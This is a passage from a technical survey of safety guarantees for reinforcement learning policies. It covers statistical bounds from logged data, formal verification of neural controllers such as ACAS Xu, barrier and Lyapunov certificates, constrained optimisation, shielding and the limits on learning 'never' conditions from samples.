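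The strictest version of the bound requires no assumption about the shape of the data. It scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies each by its weight to get Xᵢ, and caps large values at a limit c. For n episodes the bound is

average of min(Xᵢ, c) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2v ln(2/δ) / n),

where v is the variance of the capped values. Capping can only lower the average, so it can't make a policy look better than it is. But the second term grows with c. With δ = 0.05 and c = 100, it takes about 8,600 episodes to reduce that term to 0.1. Two other versions, based on the t-test and on resampling the data, give tighter bounds, but their error rate can exceed δ.

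Thomas and colleagues tried the algorithm on mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With the strict bound, the algorithm never changed the policy when it had 50 logged episodes, but 900 were enough to improve the policy and 5,000 were enough to find the best one. Keeping the candidate close to the old policy when data were scarce reduced the number of episodes needed for an improvement from 900 to 400. The numbers are this low partly because the search favours candidates whose weights are small enough to pass.

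They also tested a version that repeats the procedure as new data arrive, using three tasks, including an advertising task built from a large company's records. With resampling, it could improve on the initial policy after as few as 50 episodes. It accepted bad policies in fewer than 0.6 per cent of cases on mountain car and in none on the other two tasks, although the permitted rate, δ, was 5 per cent.

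The guarantee weakens with repetition. The original paper gave 2δ as the limit on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. With δ at 5 per cent, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in ten rounds could therefore be up to 50 per cent. The version used in the experiments also reuses old test data when it searches for later candidates, so its strict guarantee holds only until the first change of policy.

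The bound concerns the average return, so a policy with a rare, severe accident could still pass. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, presented a more general framework, known as Seldonian algorithms, in which users specify the undesirable behaviour directly. The user supplies a measure g of the behaviour, defined so that g is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

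P(g(returned solution) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The procedure again chooses a candidate on one part of the data, tests it on the other, and returns nothing if it fails. One demonstration used records of 43,303 students to predict their grades in the first three semesters from their entrance exams. In that case, g could be the difference between the average errors for men and women, minus the largest difference the user would accept. For a system that recommends insulin doses, g could be the increase in dangerously low blood sugar compared with the current treatment.

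Such a constraint can limit falls in the corridor separately from deliveries, but it doesn't reduce the evidence needed. Showing that falls happen in fewer than one in 1,000 episodes still takes the equivalent of 3,000 failure-free episodes of the new policy. With logs from the 50/50 policy in the 20-step example, that would be roughly 60 million logged episodes.

### When conditions change

All of these bounds hold only for the distribution that supplied the data. Suppose a car fails on 10 per cent of trips in fog and never otherwise, and 0.5 per cent of test trips are foggy. Its failure rate in testing is one in 2,000, so it could well pass a test that requires a rate below one in 1,000. In a winter with fog on 20 per cent of trips, the same policy would fail on one trip in 50, even though the test was accurate. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their own guarantees, and note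 that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day because customers' behaviour keeps changing.

A robust bound allows in advance for a stated range of differences between testing and use. If no situation is more than Λ times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most Λ times the rate in testing, because each failing situation contributes at most Λ times as much. To allow for Λ = 10, a tester needs 30,000 failure-free trials instead of 3,000 to support a claim that the failure rate in use is at most one in 1,000. The fog example has Λ = 40 and would need 120,000. If something happens in use that never happened in testing, such as snow, Λ is infinite and the bound puts no useful limit on the failure rate.

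Conformal methods set a safety margin from past errors. Suppose a robot predicts where pedestrians will be in one second, and an engineer records the error in 999 cases. If the next case comes from the same distribution, its error is as likely to be the largest as any of the 999 recorded errors. A margin equal to the largest recorded error will therefore be too small with probability at most one in 1,000. The method requires no knowledge of how the predictor works, but it protects only against prediction errors, so a robot with the right margin can still make a bad decision.

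If pedestrians start to behave differently, the argument fails, because the new case is no longer equally likely to have any rank. One remedy is to weight the recorded cases by how much more common such cases have become. This requires an estimate of the change, and large weights cause the same trouble as they do with logged data. Another remedy is to widen the margin after every miss and narrow it slowly otherwise. This can keep the long-run frequency of misses near a target even if the distribution keeps changing, but the margin widens only after the robot has misjudged somebody's position.

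## What can be proved about a policy after training?

Testing bounds how often a policy fails under the conditions the tests were drawn from. A formal proof can cover every situation in a stated set, however rare, because it works from the policy's weights rather than a sample of its behaviour.

The simplest proofs concern a single decision. An engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs, and tries to prove that

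∀ x ∈ X: f(x) ∉ Y,

where f is the network. For example, X could contain every sensor reading that an obstacle just ahead might produce, and Y every output that makes the robot drive forward. X contains infinitely many readings, so no finite number of tests can establish the property alone.

### Bounding a small network by hand

Suppose a delivery robot measures its distance x from the centre line of a corridor, in metres, with negative values on the left. A network with two hidden neurons decides how hard to brake:

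h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The function max(0, ·), called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1.

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and upper bound on each neuron's value, one layer at a time. Here h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 2]. The upper bound of 2 is above 1.5, so the check is inconclusive. Either some input breaks the property or the bound is too loose.

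The bound is too loose here because y equals |x|, which never exceeds 1. h₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1 and h₂ only at x = −1, but their separate intervals allow both to be 1 at once. Splitting the input set at 0 fixes this. For x in [−1, 0], h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. By symmetry, the same bound holds for x in [0, 1], which proves the property.

Bounds written in terms of x can avoid the split. On [−1, 1], h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds like these with splitting. It won the 2026 edition of an annual contest for such tools, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

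Splitting can become very expensive. Cutting each of five inputs into four parts gives 1,024 pieces. A verifier can split on neurons instead, since fixing each ReLU as either on or off makes the network linear, but n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard. Their proof builds logical formulas out of neurons. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

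1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such formula quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Particular networks can still be much easier than the worst case.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had computed the advice by solving a decision process with a known model, and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. To save memory, researchers replaced the table with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. These networks are policies, but they learned to reproduce the table rather than learning by trial and reward.

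Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those could not rule out wrong advice at inputs between the tested ones.

The method, also called Reluplex, extends a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It lets a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, corrects these inconsistencies one by one, and splits on a neuron only after repeated corrections. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to fix all the others. The table shows seven of the ten properties. The method also proved the other three, each on one network.

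| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
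| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Not given |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable because the property had been too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so an aircraft that is already turning may be advised to continue even when the other aircraft is far away. The violation in the last row was a real fault. The network's output differed from the original table for that input, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

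Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues limited the rounding errors but acknowledged that their results were not strictly guaranteed. The properties also concern only the network's advice. Proving that the aircraft stay apart would require a model of how both move.

### What current verifiers can handle

The ACAS Xu checks have become a standard benchmark. Ladner and colleagues gave verifiers 116 seconds for each of 186 checks, some of which originally took days.

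A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The 2026 contest included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the checks on it changed only a single pixel. The contest's vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because the team that proposed them made them small enough to verify. They classified about 60 per cent of small images correctly, and the checks tested whether changing every pixel by at most 1/255 of its range could alter the answer. In a separate trial on larger image classifiers trained for robustness, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 checks unfinished after 1,000 seconds each.

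A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. The contest awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and it includes some problems with known answers so that organisers can catch faulty tools. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was built in two months with an AI coding assistant. Rounding can also make verifiers disagree. Under earlier rules, one verifier could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample that fell slightly outside the limits. The 2026 rules are stricter, but results very close to a limit can still depend on the software that runs the network.

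### Mapping the unsafe inputs

When a property fails, one counterexample does not show how much of the input set is unsafe. Enumeration methods try to find the whole unsafe region, so that engineers can collect more training data there or keep the system away from it. Marzari and colleagues compare four such methods on VCAS, a task based on vertical collision avoidance.

| Method | Share of unsafe region found | Error | Time |
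|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 seconds |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 seconds |
| ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 seconds |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 seconds |

RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method, was about 21,000 times as fast as exact enumeration. But it missed nearly a tenth of the unsafe region, so an engineer can't assume that everything outside the region it found is safe. Its results are still useful for choosing training data, where missing part of the region does less harm. On a harder task, Dubin's rejoin, RF-ProVe found 90.08 per cent of the region in 66 seconds, while PREMAP found 78.7 per cent in 656 seconds.

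### From one decision to a whole run

A policy can pass every one-step check and still become unsafe over a long run, so verifiers also use closed-loop reachability analysis. The analysis starts from a set of possible states, bounds the actions the policy could take in them, uses a model of the environment to bound the states those actions could lead to, and repeats.

Suppose the delivery robot now steers towards the centre of the corridor. Its policy is u = −0.5x, and each command moves it sideways by u, so

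x′ = x + u = 0.5x.

The robot starts within 1 metre of the centre, and the walls are 1.2 metres from the centre. After one step, the set of possible positions shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5]. The new set lies inside the old one, so the robot can never leave [−1, 1] or reach the walls.

A verifier that bounds x and u separately finds x in [−1, 1] and u in [−0.5, 0.5], and adds them to get [−1.5, 1.5], which crosses the walls. Each further step multiplies the bound by 1.5, so after ten steps it is 58 metres from the centre, when the true limit is 1 millimetre. The error grows because each step starts from the inflated set of the step before, and because the bounds ignore that the robot steers left exactly when it is on the right.

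Splitting also tightens this bound. If the verifier cuts the positions into cells 0.1 metres wide before each step, it falls to 0.55 after one step and settles near 0.1. This takes 20 cells at the start, but a system with six state variables, each cut as finely, would need 64 million.

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) also bound the states between decisions, since a robot might touch a wall and move away before its next command. They note that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, meaning no algorithm can always give the answer. Verifiers therefore compute sets that contain every reachable state but also some unreachable ones. If such a set avoids the forbidden states, the policy is safe under the model; otherwise, it may be safe or unsafe.

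### Certificates that avoid the long calculation

A certificate is a function of the state that reduces a claim about all future steps to conditions on a single step. A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target state, here x = 0. It must satisfy

V(0) = 0; V(x) > 0 for x ≠ 0; V(x′) < V(x) for x ≠ 0.

V acts like the height of a ball in a bowl, falling at every step until the ball reaches the bottom. For the steering robot, V(x) = x² works because it is 0 only at the centre, and everywhere else V(x′) = 0.25x² is less than x².

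A barrier function B proves only that the system stays out of the forbidden states. It must satisfy

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state; B(x) > 0 for every forbidden state; if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0.

B(x) = x² − 1 meets all three conditions. It is at most 0 for starting positions within 1 metre of the centre. At the walls and beyond, it is at least 1.44 − 1 = 0.44. And if x² ≤ 1, then B(x′) = 0.25x² − 1 is at most −0.75.

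The barrier proof still works if an uneven floor pushes the robot by up to 0.5 metres per step, because a robot within 1 metre of the centre then ends the step at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 metre away. The Lyapunov proof fails in that case, since a push can move the robot away from the centre and increase V.

Both proofs depend on the model of the motor. If a technician connected the motor backwards, the same policy would give x′ = x + 0.5x = 1.5x, and a robot starting 1 metre from the centre would hit the wall on its first step. Every one-step proof about the network would still hold. An engineer can allow for some uncertainty by proving the result for a range of models. If the motor moves the robot g times as far as commanded, then x′ = (1 − 0.5g)x, and without pushes the barrier conditions hold for any g from 0 to 4, a range that excludes the reversed motor, which has g = −1.

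For complicated systems, researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate. They then have to prove that this network meets the conditions in all the relevant states, which is another verification problem. In the 2026 contest, such checks covered systems with two to six state variables. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a report from the α,β-CROWN team that a new technique more than halved the time needed to check neural Lyapunov functions.

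For one of these benchmarks, Ladner and colleagues describe a Lyapunov check for a simulated quadrotor whose dynamics came from a small network trained to approximate the quadrotor's motion. A successful proof therefore applies only to the approximation. Extending it to the quadrotor would require a bound on the network's approximation error.

Engineers can also use a certificate at runtime to override unsafe actions, but here it serves only to prove properties of a fixed policy.

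### Repairing a controller that fails verification

Retraining after a failed proof can change the policy everywhere and introduce new faults. Blocking the last action before the failure may be too late, since a car approaching an obstacle, for example, may already be going too fast to stop. Kresse and colleagues' repair method, ReachECO, looks for an earlier point where a different action would have avoided the danger.

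The method works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. It calculates the reachable states forward in time until some of them could enter a forbidden region, then searches for other actions that keep those states safe. If it finds none, it goes back one step and searches again. Two dangerous situations may need different actions in the same cell, so a solver combines the changes, favouring controllers close to the original. The method then repeats the reachability analysis from the first step the changes affect.

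The researchers tried it on three simulated tasks:

- In cruise control, the method repaired all five trained controllers and proved that they would never hit the car ahead, for any length of time. When the researchers specified only the forbidden states, verification and repair took about 19 seconds. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. By comparison, further training with a method that penalises violations did not make any controller completely safe even in tests.
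- In a docking task, the controller with the most unsafe behaviour needed changes to 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of the total.
- In a driving task, the original controller had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but the analysis found a possible failure after three steps. Changing 39 cells was enough for a proof, and the repair took 42 seconds.

Kresse and colleagues say that the changed cells in the driving result may correspond to rare failures or merely to loose bounds, so the result does not show that the tests had missed a real danger. Even a thousand runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

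The repair search becomes slow when the fatal mistake comes many steps before the failure. In a smaller version of the cruise-control task, the search took 163 seconds without any record of the states from which a collision was unavoidable, and 3 seconds when the researchers supplied the exact set of these states. That set is seldom available for complicated systems. The researchers also had to derive bounds on the motion separately for each task, and all three tasks have few state variables.

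### What remains out of reach

Policies with memory are harder to verify because the same observation can lead to different actions. A proof about a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, has to cover every state that a real history could produce. Marzari and colleagues explain that existing methods often include states that no history could produce, which leads to false alarms. Transformers are also difficult because their attention layers aren't made of straight-line pieces like ReLUs, and because they may take in histories of varying length. The 8-billion-parameter language model that Khatri and colleagues trained is about 100,000 times as large as the transformers in the 2026 contest.

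With camera input, the harder problem is describing the set X, because nobody can list the pixel values of every possible image of a taxiway. One benchmark in the contest replaces the camera with a generator network, which produces an image from an aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. Joining the generator to the controller reduces the input from an image to four numbers, but the proof then covers only images that the generator can produce. If none of those images includes a parked vehicle, the proof doesn't cover how the controller responds to one.

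When several policies interact, the number of possible states multiplies. Five robots with 100 possible states each have 10 billion joint states. Verifying each robot separately takes much less computation but can miss failures that the robots cause together. Two robots might each satisfy "never enter an occupied tile" and still collide by entering the same empty tile at the same moment. Marzari and colleagues list it as an open question when separate proofs are enough to show that the whole team is safe.

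Finally, someone has to write the property down. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe temporal logic, which adds operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to ordinary logic. One of their examples is a robot that must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room when it is busy, and visit the break room at least once:

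□◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C) ∧ ◇B.

Each symbol needs a rule that determines from the state whether it is true. Such a rule is easy to write for "the robot is in the conference room" and harder for "the robot is in somebody's way". Nobody has one for "the robot treats visitors considerately". Proposals to prove advanced AI systems safe face the same difficulty with words like "harm". People can judge examples of considerate or harmful behaviour, but their judgements support only a statistical estimate for similar cases.

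## Can safety be enforced while a policy learns and acts?

A proof about a finished policy does not prevent accidents during training. A learner without information about the stairs in the corridor can discover the danger only by falling. If it starts on the middle tile and picks directions at random, half of its deliveries end on the stairs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, accept that a learner can avoid every undesirable state while exploring only if it is given outside knowledge. Methods for safe learning differ in the knowledge they use and the strength of the guarantee it supports.

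### Limits on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to the usual reward. For example, the cost could be 1 for each accident and 0 otherwise. If J(π) is a policy's expected return and C(π) its expected total cost per episode, the problem is

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

With d = 0.1, a policy can satisfy the constraint while having one collision in one episode out of ten, or 100 collisions in one episode out of a thousand.

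Discounting can loosen the limit further. *TRC* (2023) writes the constraint with discounted costs, so later accidents count for less. With γ = 0.99, an accident at step 200 counts as 0.13. If every accident happened at that step, a limit of 0.1 would allow accidents in about three-quarters of episodes.

The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a penalty and adjusts its size during training. It looks for a solution to

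max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ [C(π) − d].

The learner improves its policy for the current penalty λ, measures the cost, and then updates the penalty:

λ ← max(0, λ + η [C(π) − d]),

where η is a step size. The penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

In the corridor, suppose the limit allows falls on 0.5 per cent of deliveries. "Always drive right" falls on 1.2 per cent, while the cautious policy, which stops on tile 1, never falls but delivers only 89 per cent of parcels. As before, the cautious policy becomes better than "always drive right" once the penalty exceeds about 8. The best solution overall is to use "always drive right" on 41 per cent of deliveries and the cautious policy on the rest, which meets the limit exactly and delivers 93 per cent of parcels.

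The method can cause many accidents before λ is large enough. Suppose the robot already drives right everywhere, λ starts at 0, the step size η is 100, and each update uses 1,000 deliveries. Raising λ above 8 takes 12 updates, during which the robot falls about 146 times. A larger step size would shorten this period but make λ overshoot.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm meant to control cost at every update. CPO uses data from the current policy to estimate how a change would affect return and cost. Among the changes that keep the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one, it picks the one with the highest estimated return. This approximates an update that provably satisfies the constraint but whose steps would be too small to be practical. According to *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), CPO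 bounds the worst-case violation at each update. A policy can therefore exceed the limit by some amount during training, and the limit still applies to an average.

### The price of allowing no violation

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculated how much data a constraint adds for a learner with a simulator that it can query at any state. If the final policy may miss both the best return and the limit by ε, the number of samples grows at the same rate as without a constraint, SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²). If the policy has to meet the limit exactly, the number grows as

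SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²).

Here ζ is the gap between the constraint's limit and the expected cost of the safest possible policy, so it measures how much room the constraint leaves. Vaswani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the extra samples in the worst case.

The extra factor arises because a learner with imperfect estimates needs a safety margin, so it has to aim for a stricter limit than the real one. Tightening the limit by Δ can reduce the return by about Δ/(ζ(1 − γ)), so keeping the loss to at most ε restricts the margin to about ε(1 − γ)ζ. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and ζ = 10, that margin is 0.1. The learner then has to estimate costs to within 0.1 instead of 1, which takes 100 times as many samples. With ζ = 1, it takes 10,000 times as many.

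Accidents can still happen under this stricter result, because "zero violation" means only that the expected cost is within the limit. The corridor mixture with a fall on 0.5 per cent of deliveries would qualify. The guarantee also covers only the policy the algorithm returns. To build its estimates, the algorithm tries every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real staircase.

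### Building a shield

A shield checks each action before the system carries it out. Suppose a robot moves on the grid below using the commands up, down, left and right. If it drives into an outer wall, it stays where it is. Tile i is a pit. Tile f is a ramp, where any command may make the robot slide into the pit. Tile e is wet, and any command there may make it slide onto the ramp. On the other tiles, commands work reliably.

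| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | c |
| d | e (wet) | f (ramp) |
| g | h | i (pit) |

The shield needs the set of tiles from which the robot can stay safe for ever. An algorithm can find it by starting with every tile except the pit, then repeatedly removing each tile where every command might lead outside the set:

1. Tile f goes first, because every command there might lead to the pit.
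2. Tile e goes next, because every command there might lead to f.
3. Each of the remaining tiles has at least one command that is certain to stay among them, so the algorithm stops.

The safe set is a, b, c, d, g and h. The shield blocks the five commands that could take the robot out of it: down from b, down from c, right from d, and up or right from h. Only right from h leads directly into the pit. A rule based only on the next step would allow the other four, which could take the robot to the ramp or the wet tile, where no command could guarantee its safety.

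Alshiekh and colleagues use the same procedure for more complicated rules, treating the task as a game between the system and an environment that makes the worst possible moves. In one example, a valve controls the flow into a 100-litre water tank. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in and up to 1 litre may flow out each second. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield stops the learner from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow with no outflow could fill the tank.

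The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it. Replacement works with any policy, including one that has finished training. But a learner that never observes the consequences of its unsafe choices may keep making them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

The team demonstrated the approach on small problems:

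| System | What the shield prevents | Time to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | Crashes; more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | Crashes into walls or another robot | 0.6 seconds |
| Simulated car driving round a block | Hitting a wall | 2 seconds |
| Water tank, a game with 602 states | Overflow, running dry, switching too soon | Under 1 second |

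The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. The team also shielded a DQN agent in the Atari game Seaquest, forcing its submarine to surface before the oxygen ran out. The agent learned from screen images, but the shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. A real robot with only a camera would need another system to estimate such quantities, and the guarantee would depend on the accuracy of those estimates.

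The shield needs a model that includes everything the environment might do, although it can leave out details that don't affect safety. If tile d were also wet and the model omitted this, the shield would let the robot drive onto d and slide from there to e. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main downside of their approach, and argue that it is unavoidable whenever the safe actions depend on the state.

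Shielding is still limited to small systems in practice. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that connects shields to standard training code. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that their tool only works for small state spaces because it lists every state individually. Marzari and colleagues also report that shielding has mainly been demonstrated on small, discrete tasks.

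### Shields that allow some risk

A shield that allows no risk would make the corridor robot follow the cautious policy, because either drive command on tile 1 could send it down the stairs. Pranger and Könighofer's tool can instead allow any action whose risk is below a chosen threshold. An action's risk here is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the system takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible.

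They tested this on a grid with slippery tiles next to lava, averaging five training runs per setting. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the robot had few accidents and earned high rewards early in training. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

A threshold on the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole episode. On tile 1 of the corridor, driving right has a risk of 0.1, since the robot may fall at once but can otherwise wait safely on tile 2. A threshold of 0.1 allows this, and it also allows driving left from tile 2, because the robot could then wait on tile 1. A badly trained robot could go back and forth between the two tiles, with a 65 per cent chance of falling within ten attempts to drive right from tile 1.

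*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the whole run a risk budget. Before each action, the shield divides the remaining budget among the possible next states so that the average budget after the action is no larger than before. Suppose the corridor robot starts on tile 2 with a budget of 0.02. If it deliberately drives left, it reaches tile 1 with a budget of at most 0.022, which is too little to keep driving, so it has to wait there. If it drives right and a fault sends it to tile 1, its budget there can be as high as 0.2 because this outcome was unlikely, so it can keep driving.

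The method also works when the transition probabilities are unknown. It samples every action in every state of a simulator, calculates an interval for each probability, and builds a shield for the worst values in those intervals. If 30 out of 300 drive commands reverse, for example, the 95 per cent interval for the fault rate is about 7 to 14 per cent. At 14 per cent, always driving right would cause a fall on one delivery in 39, which is over the budget of one in 50. With 300 reversals in 3,000 commands, the upper limit falls to about 11 per cent and the worst-case risk to one in 65, so the shield can allow that policy.

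But sampling alone cannot show that a transition is impossible, because the transition could be too rare to have appeared in the data. The researchers therefore assume that they know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 1 per cent, a transition that does not appear in about 300 samples can be ruled out with 95 per cent confidence.

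The team tested the method on three kinds of task, including versions of Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the safety requirement. The shields they could build met it in every test. As the number of samples grew, rewards approached those of a shield that used the true probabilities. A shield based on single best estimates often earned more with little data but frequently broke the safety requirement. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the main support for the guarantee is the proof.

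### Filtering continuous actions

A robot that can move any distance has infinitely many positions, so an algorithm can't list them as it did for the grid. A runtime safety filter instead uses a barrier function, like the one in the previous section, to correct the actions of a policy that may be unsafe.

For the steering robot, which has to stay within 1 metre of the centre, the barrier was B(x) = x² − 1. If the policy proposes a sideways move u₀ from position x, the filter finds the move u that solves

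minimise |u − u₀| subject to B(x + u) ≤ 0.

At x = 0.8, a proposed move of 0.5 would take the robot to 1.3, so the filter reduces the move to 0.2. It leaves a proposed move of 0.1 unchanged.

This version lets the robot go at full speed until it reaches the boundary. A stricter condition, B(x + u) ≤ 0.5 B(x), makes it slow down gradually. At x = 0.8, B is −0.36, so B can be at most −0.18 after the next step, and the filter allows a move of only about 0.11.

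The barrier must leave the robot enough room to stop. A robot moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. A barrier based on position alone would let it get too close to the wall to brake in time. The barrier would also have to include speed, so that the braking distance always fits within the remaining space, and calculating that distance requires accurate information about the brakes.

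Such a function is hard to find for complicated robots. Engineers who learn the barrier from data also have to verify it, as they do with certificates for a fixed policy.

### Exploring outwards from a safe start

When the safe limit is unknown, a learner can start from a setting known to be safe and try nearby ones. This requires an assumption about how quickly safety can change between neighbouring settings. A Gaussian process expresses this assumption as a probability distribution over functions. After each measurement, it estimates the safety of every untested setting, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the tested ones.

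Suppose a robot must keep a positive clearance from the shelves when it turns, and an engineer wants to find out how fast it can safely go. Before any measurement, the Gaussian process has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Its length scale, which sets how quickly clearance can change with speed, is 0.5 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, the robot measures a clearance of 20 centimetres. If z is the distance to another speed in length scales, and k = exp(−z²/2), then the estimate and the uncertainty there are

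estimate = 20k, standard deviation = 10√(1 − k²).

The learner tries only speeds where the estimate minus two standard deviations is positive. This condition holds up to z = 0.83, or about 1.42 metres per second. A good measurement at a higher speed would let the learner try faster speeds.

The calculation is only as reliable as the length scale. If clearance can change twice as quickly as the engineer assumed, the limit should have been 1.21 metres per second. If the tyres suddenly lose their grip at 1.3 metres per second, the robot could hit a shelf at a speed that the method rated as safe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues similarly criticise one reinforcement learning method that uses Gaussian processes, because its guarantees depend on the assumed distribution and on a known Lyapunov function, which is hard to construct in practice.

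### Why "never" cannot be learned from samples alone

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that every learner needs such assumptions if its goal has no time limit. LTL is linear temporal logic, the language of "always" and "eventually" from the previous section. A PAC guarantee would ensure that, after a limited number of samples, the learned policy probably satisfies the formula almost as often as the best policy would. They proved that such a guarantee is possible only if a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether a run satisfies the formula.

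A simplified version of their example has two states, "working" and "broken". A machine starts in the working state and has two buttons. One button always leaves it working, and each press of the other breaks it permanently with probability p. The learner doesn't know which button is which, and its objective is to never break the machine.

Pressing the safe button for ever satisfies the objective with probability 1. Pressing the other one for ever satisfies it with probability 0, however small p is, because the machine eventually breaks. But if the machine never breaks during training, the data look the same whichever button is dangerous, and the learner can only guess. To choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

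N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.05, that is 230 samples if p is 1 per cent and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p could be smaller still, no fixed number of samples is enough for every possible machine.

A time limit removes the problem. Suppose the goal is to keep the machine working for 100 steps, and the learner's success rate may be up to 5 percentage points below that of the best policy. If p is below about 0.0005, even the dangerous button meets this standard. If p is higher, the learner is likely to detect the danger by testing one button about 5,840 times, resetting the machine whenever it breaks. It then chooses that button only if the machine never broke. This procedure meets the standard with at least 95 per cent confidence for every value of p. Discounted reward is learnable for a similar reason, since events far in the future hardly affect it.

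The same distinction applies to the office robot described by Manganaris and colleagues. "Eventually visit the break room", "keep returning to both offices" and "never enter the conference room when it is busy" have no time limit, so they cannot have a PAC guarantee in an unknown environment. "Visit the break room within 500 steps" and "stay out of the busy conference room for the next 500 steps" can have one, but it would not cover anything the robot does after step 500.

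Yang and colleagues list other ways around the result. A learner can report the best guarantee its data support, which may be no guarantee at all. An engineer can also supply information about the environment, such as the minimum transition probability that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume. A shield avoids the problem if its model correctly identifies the button that can never break the machine, because the learner then doesn't have to discover this by trial.

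## How have learned policies been deployed where failure is costly?

Most shields and filters have protected policies only in simulators or on small tasks. A building, a fusion experiment or a hospital ward adds difficulties that those tasks leave out. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, named nine:

1. learning from fixed logs that another controller produced
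2. learning on the real system from few samples
3. large, continuous sets of states and actions
4. safety constraints that the system should never, or only rarely, break
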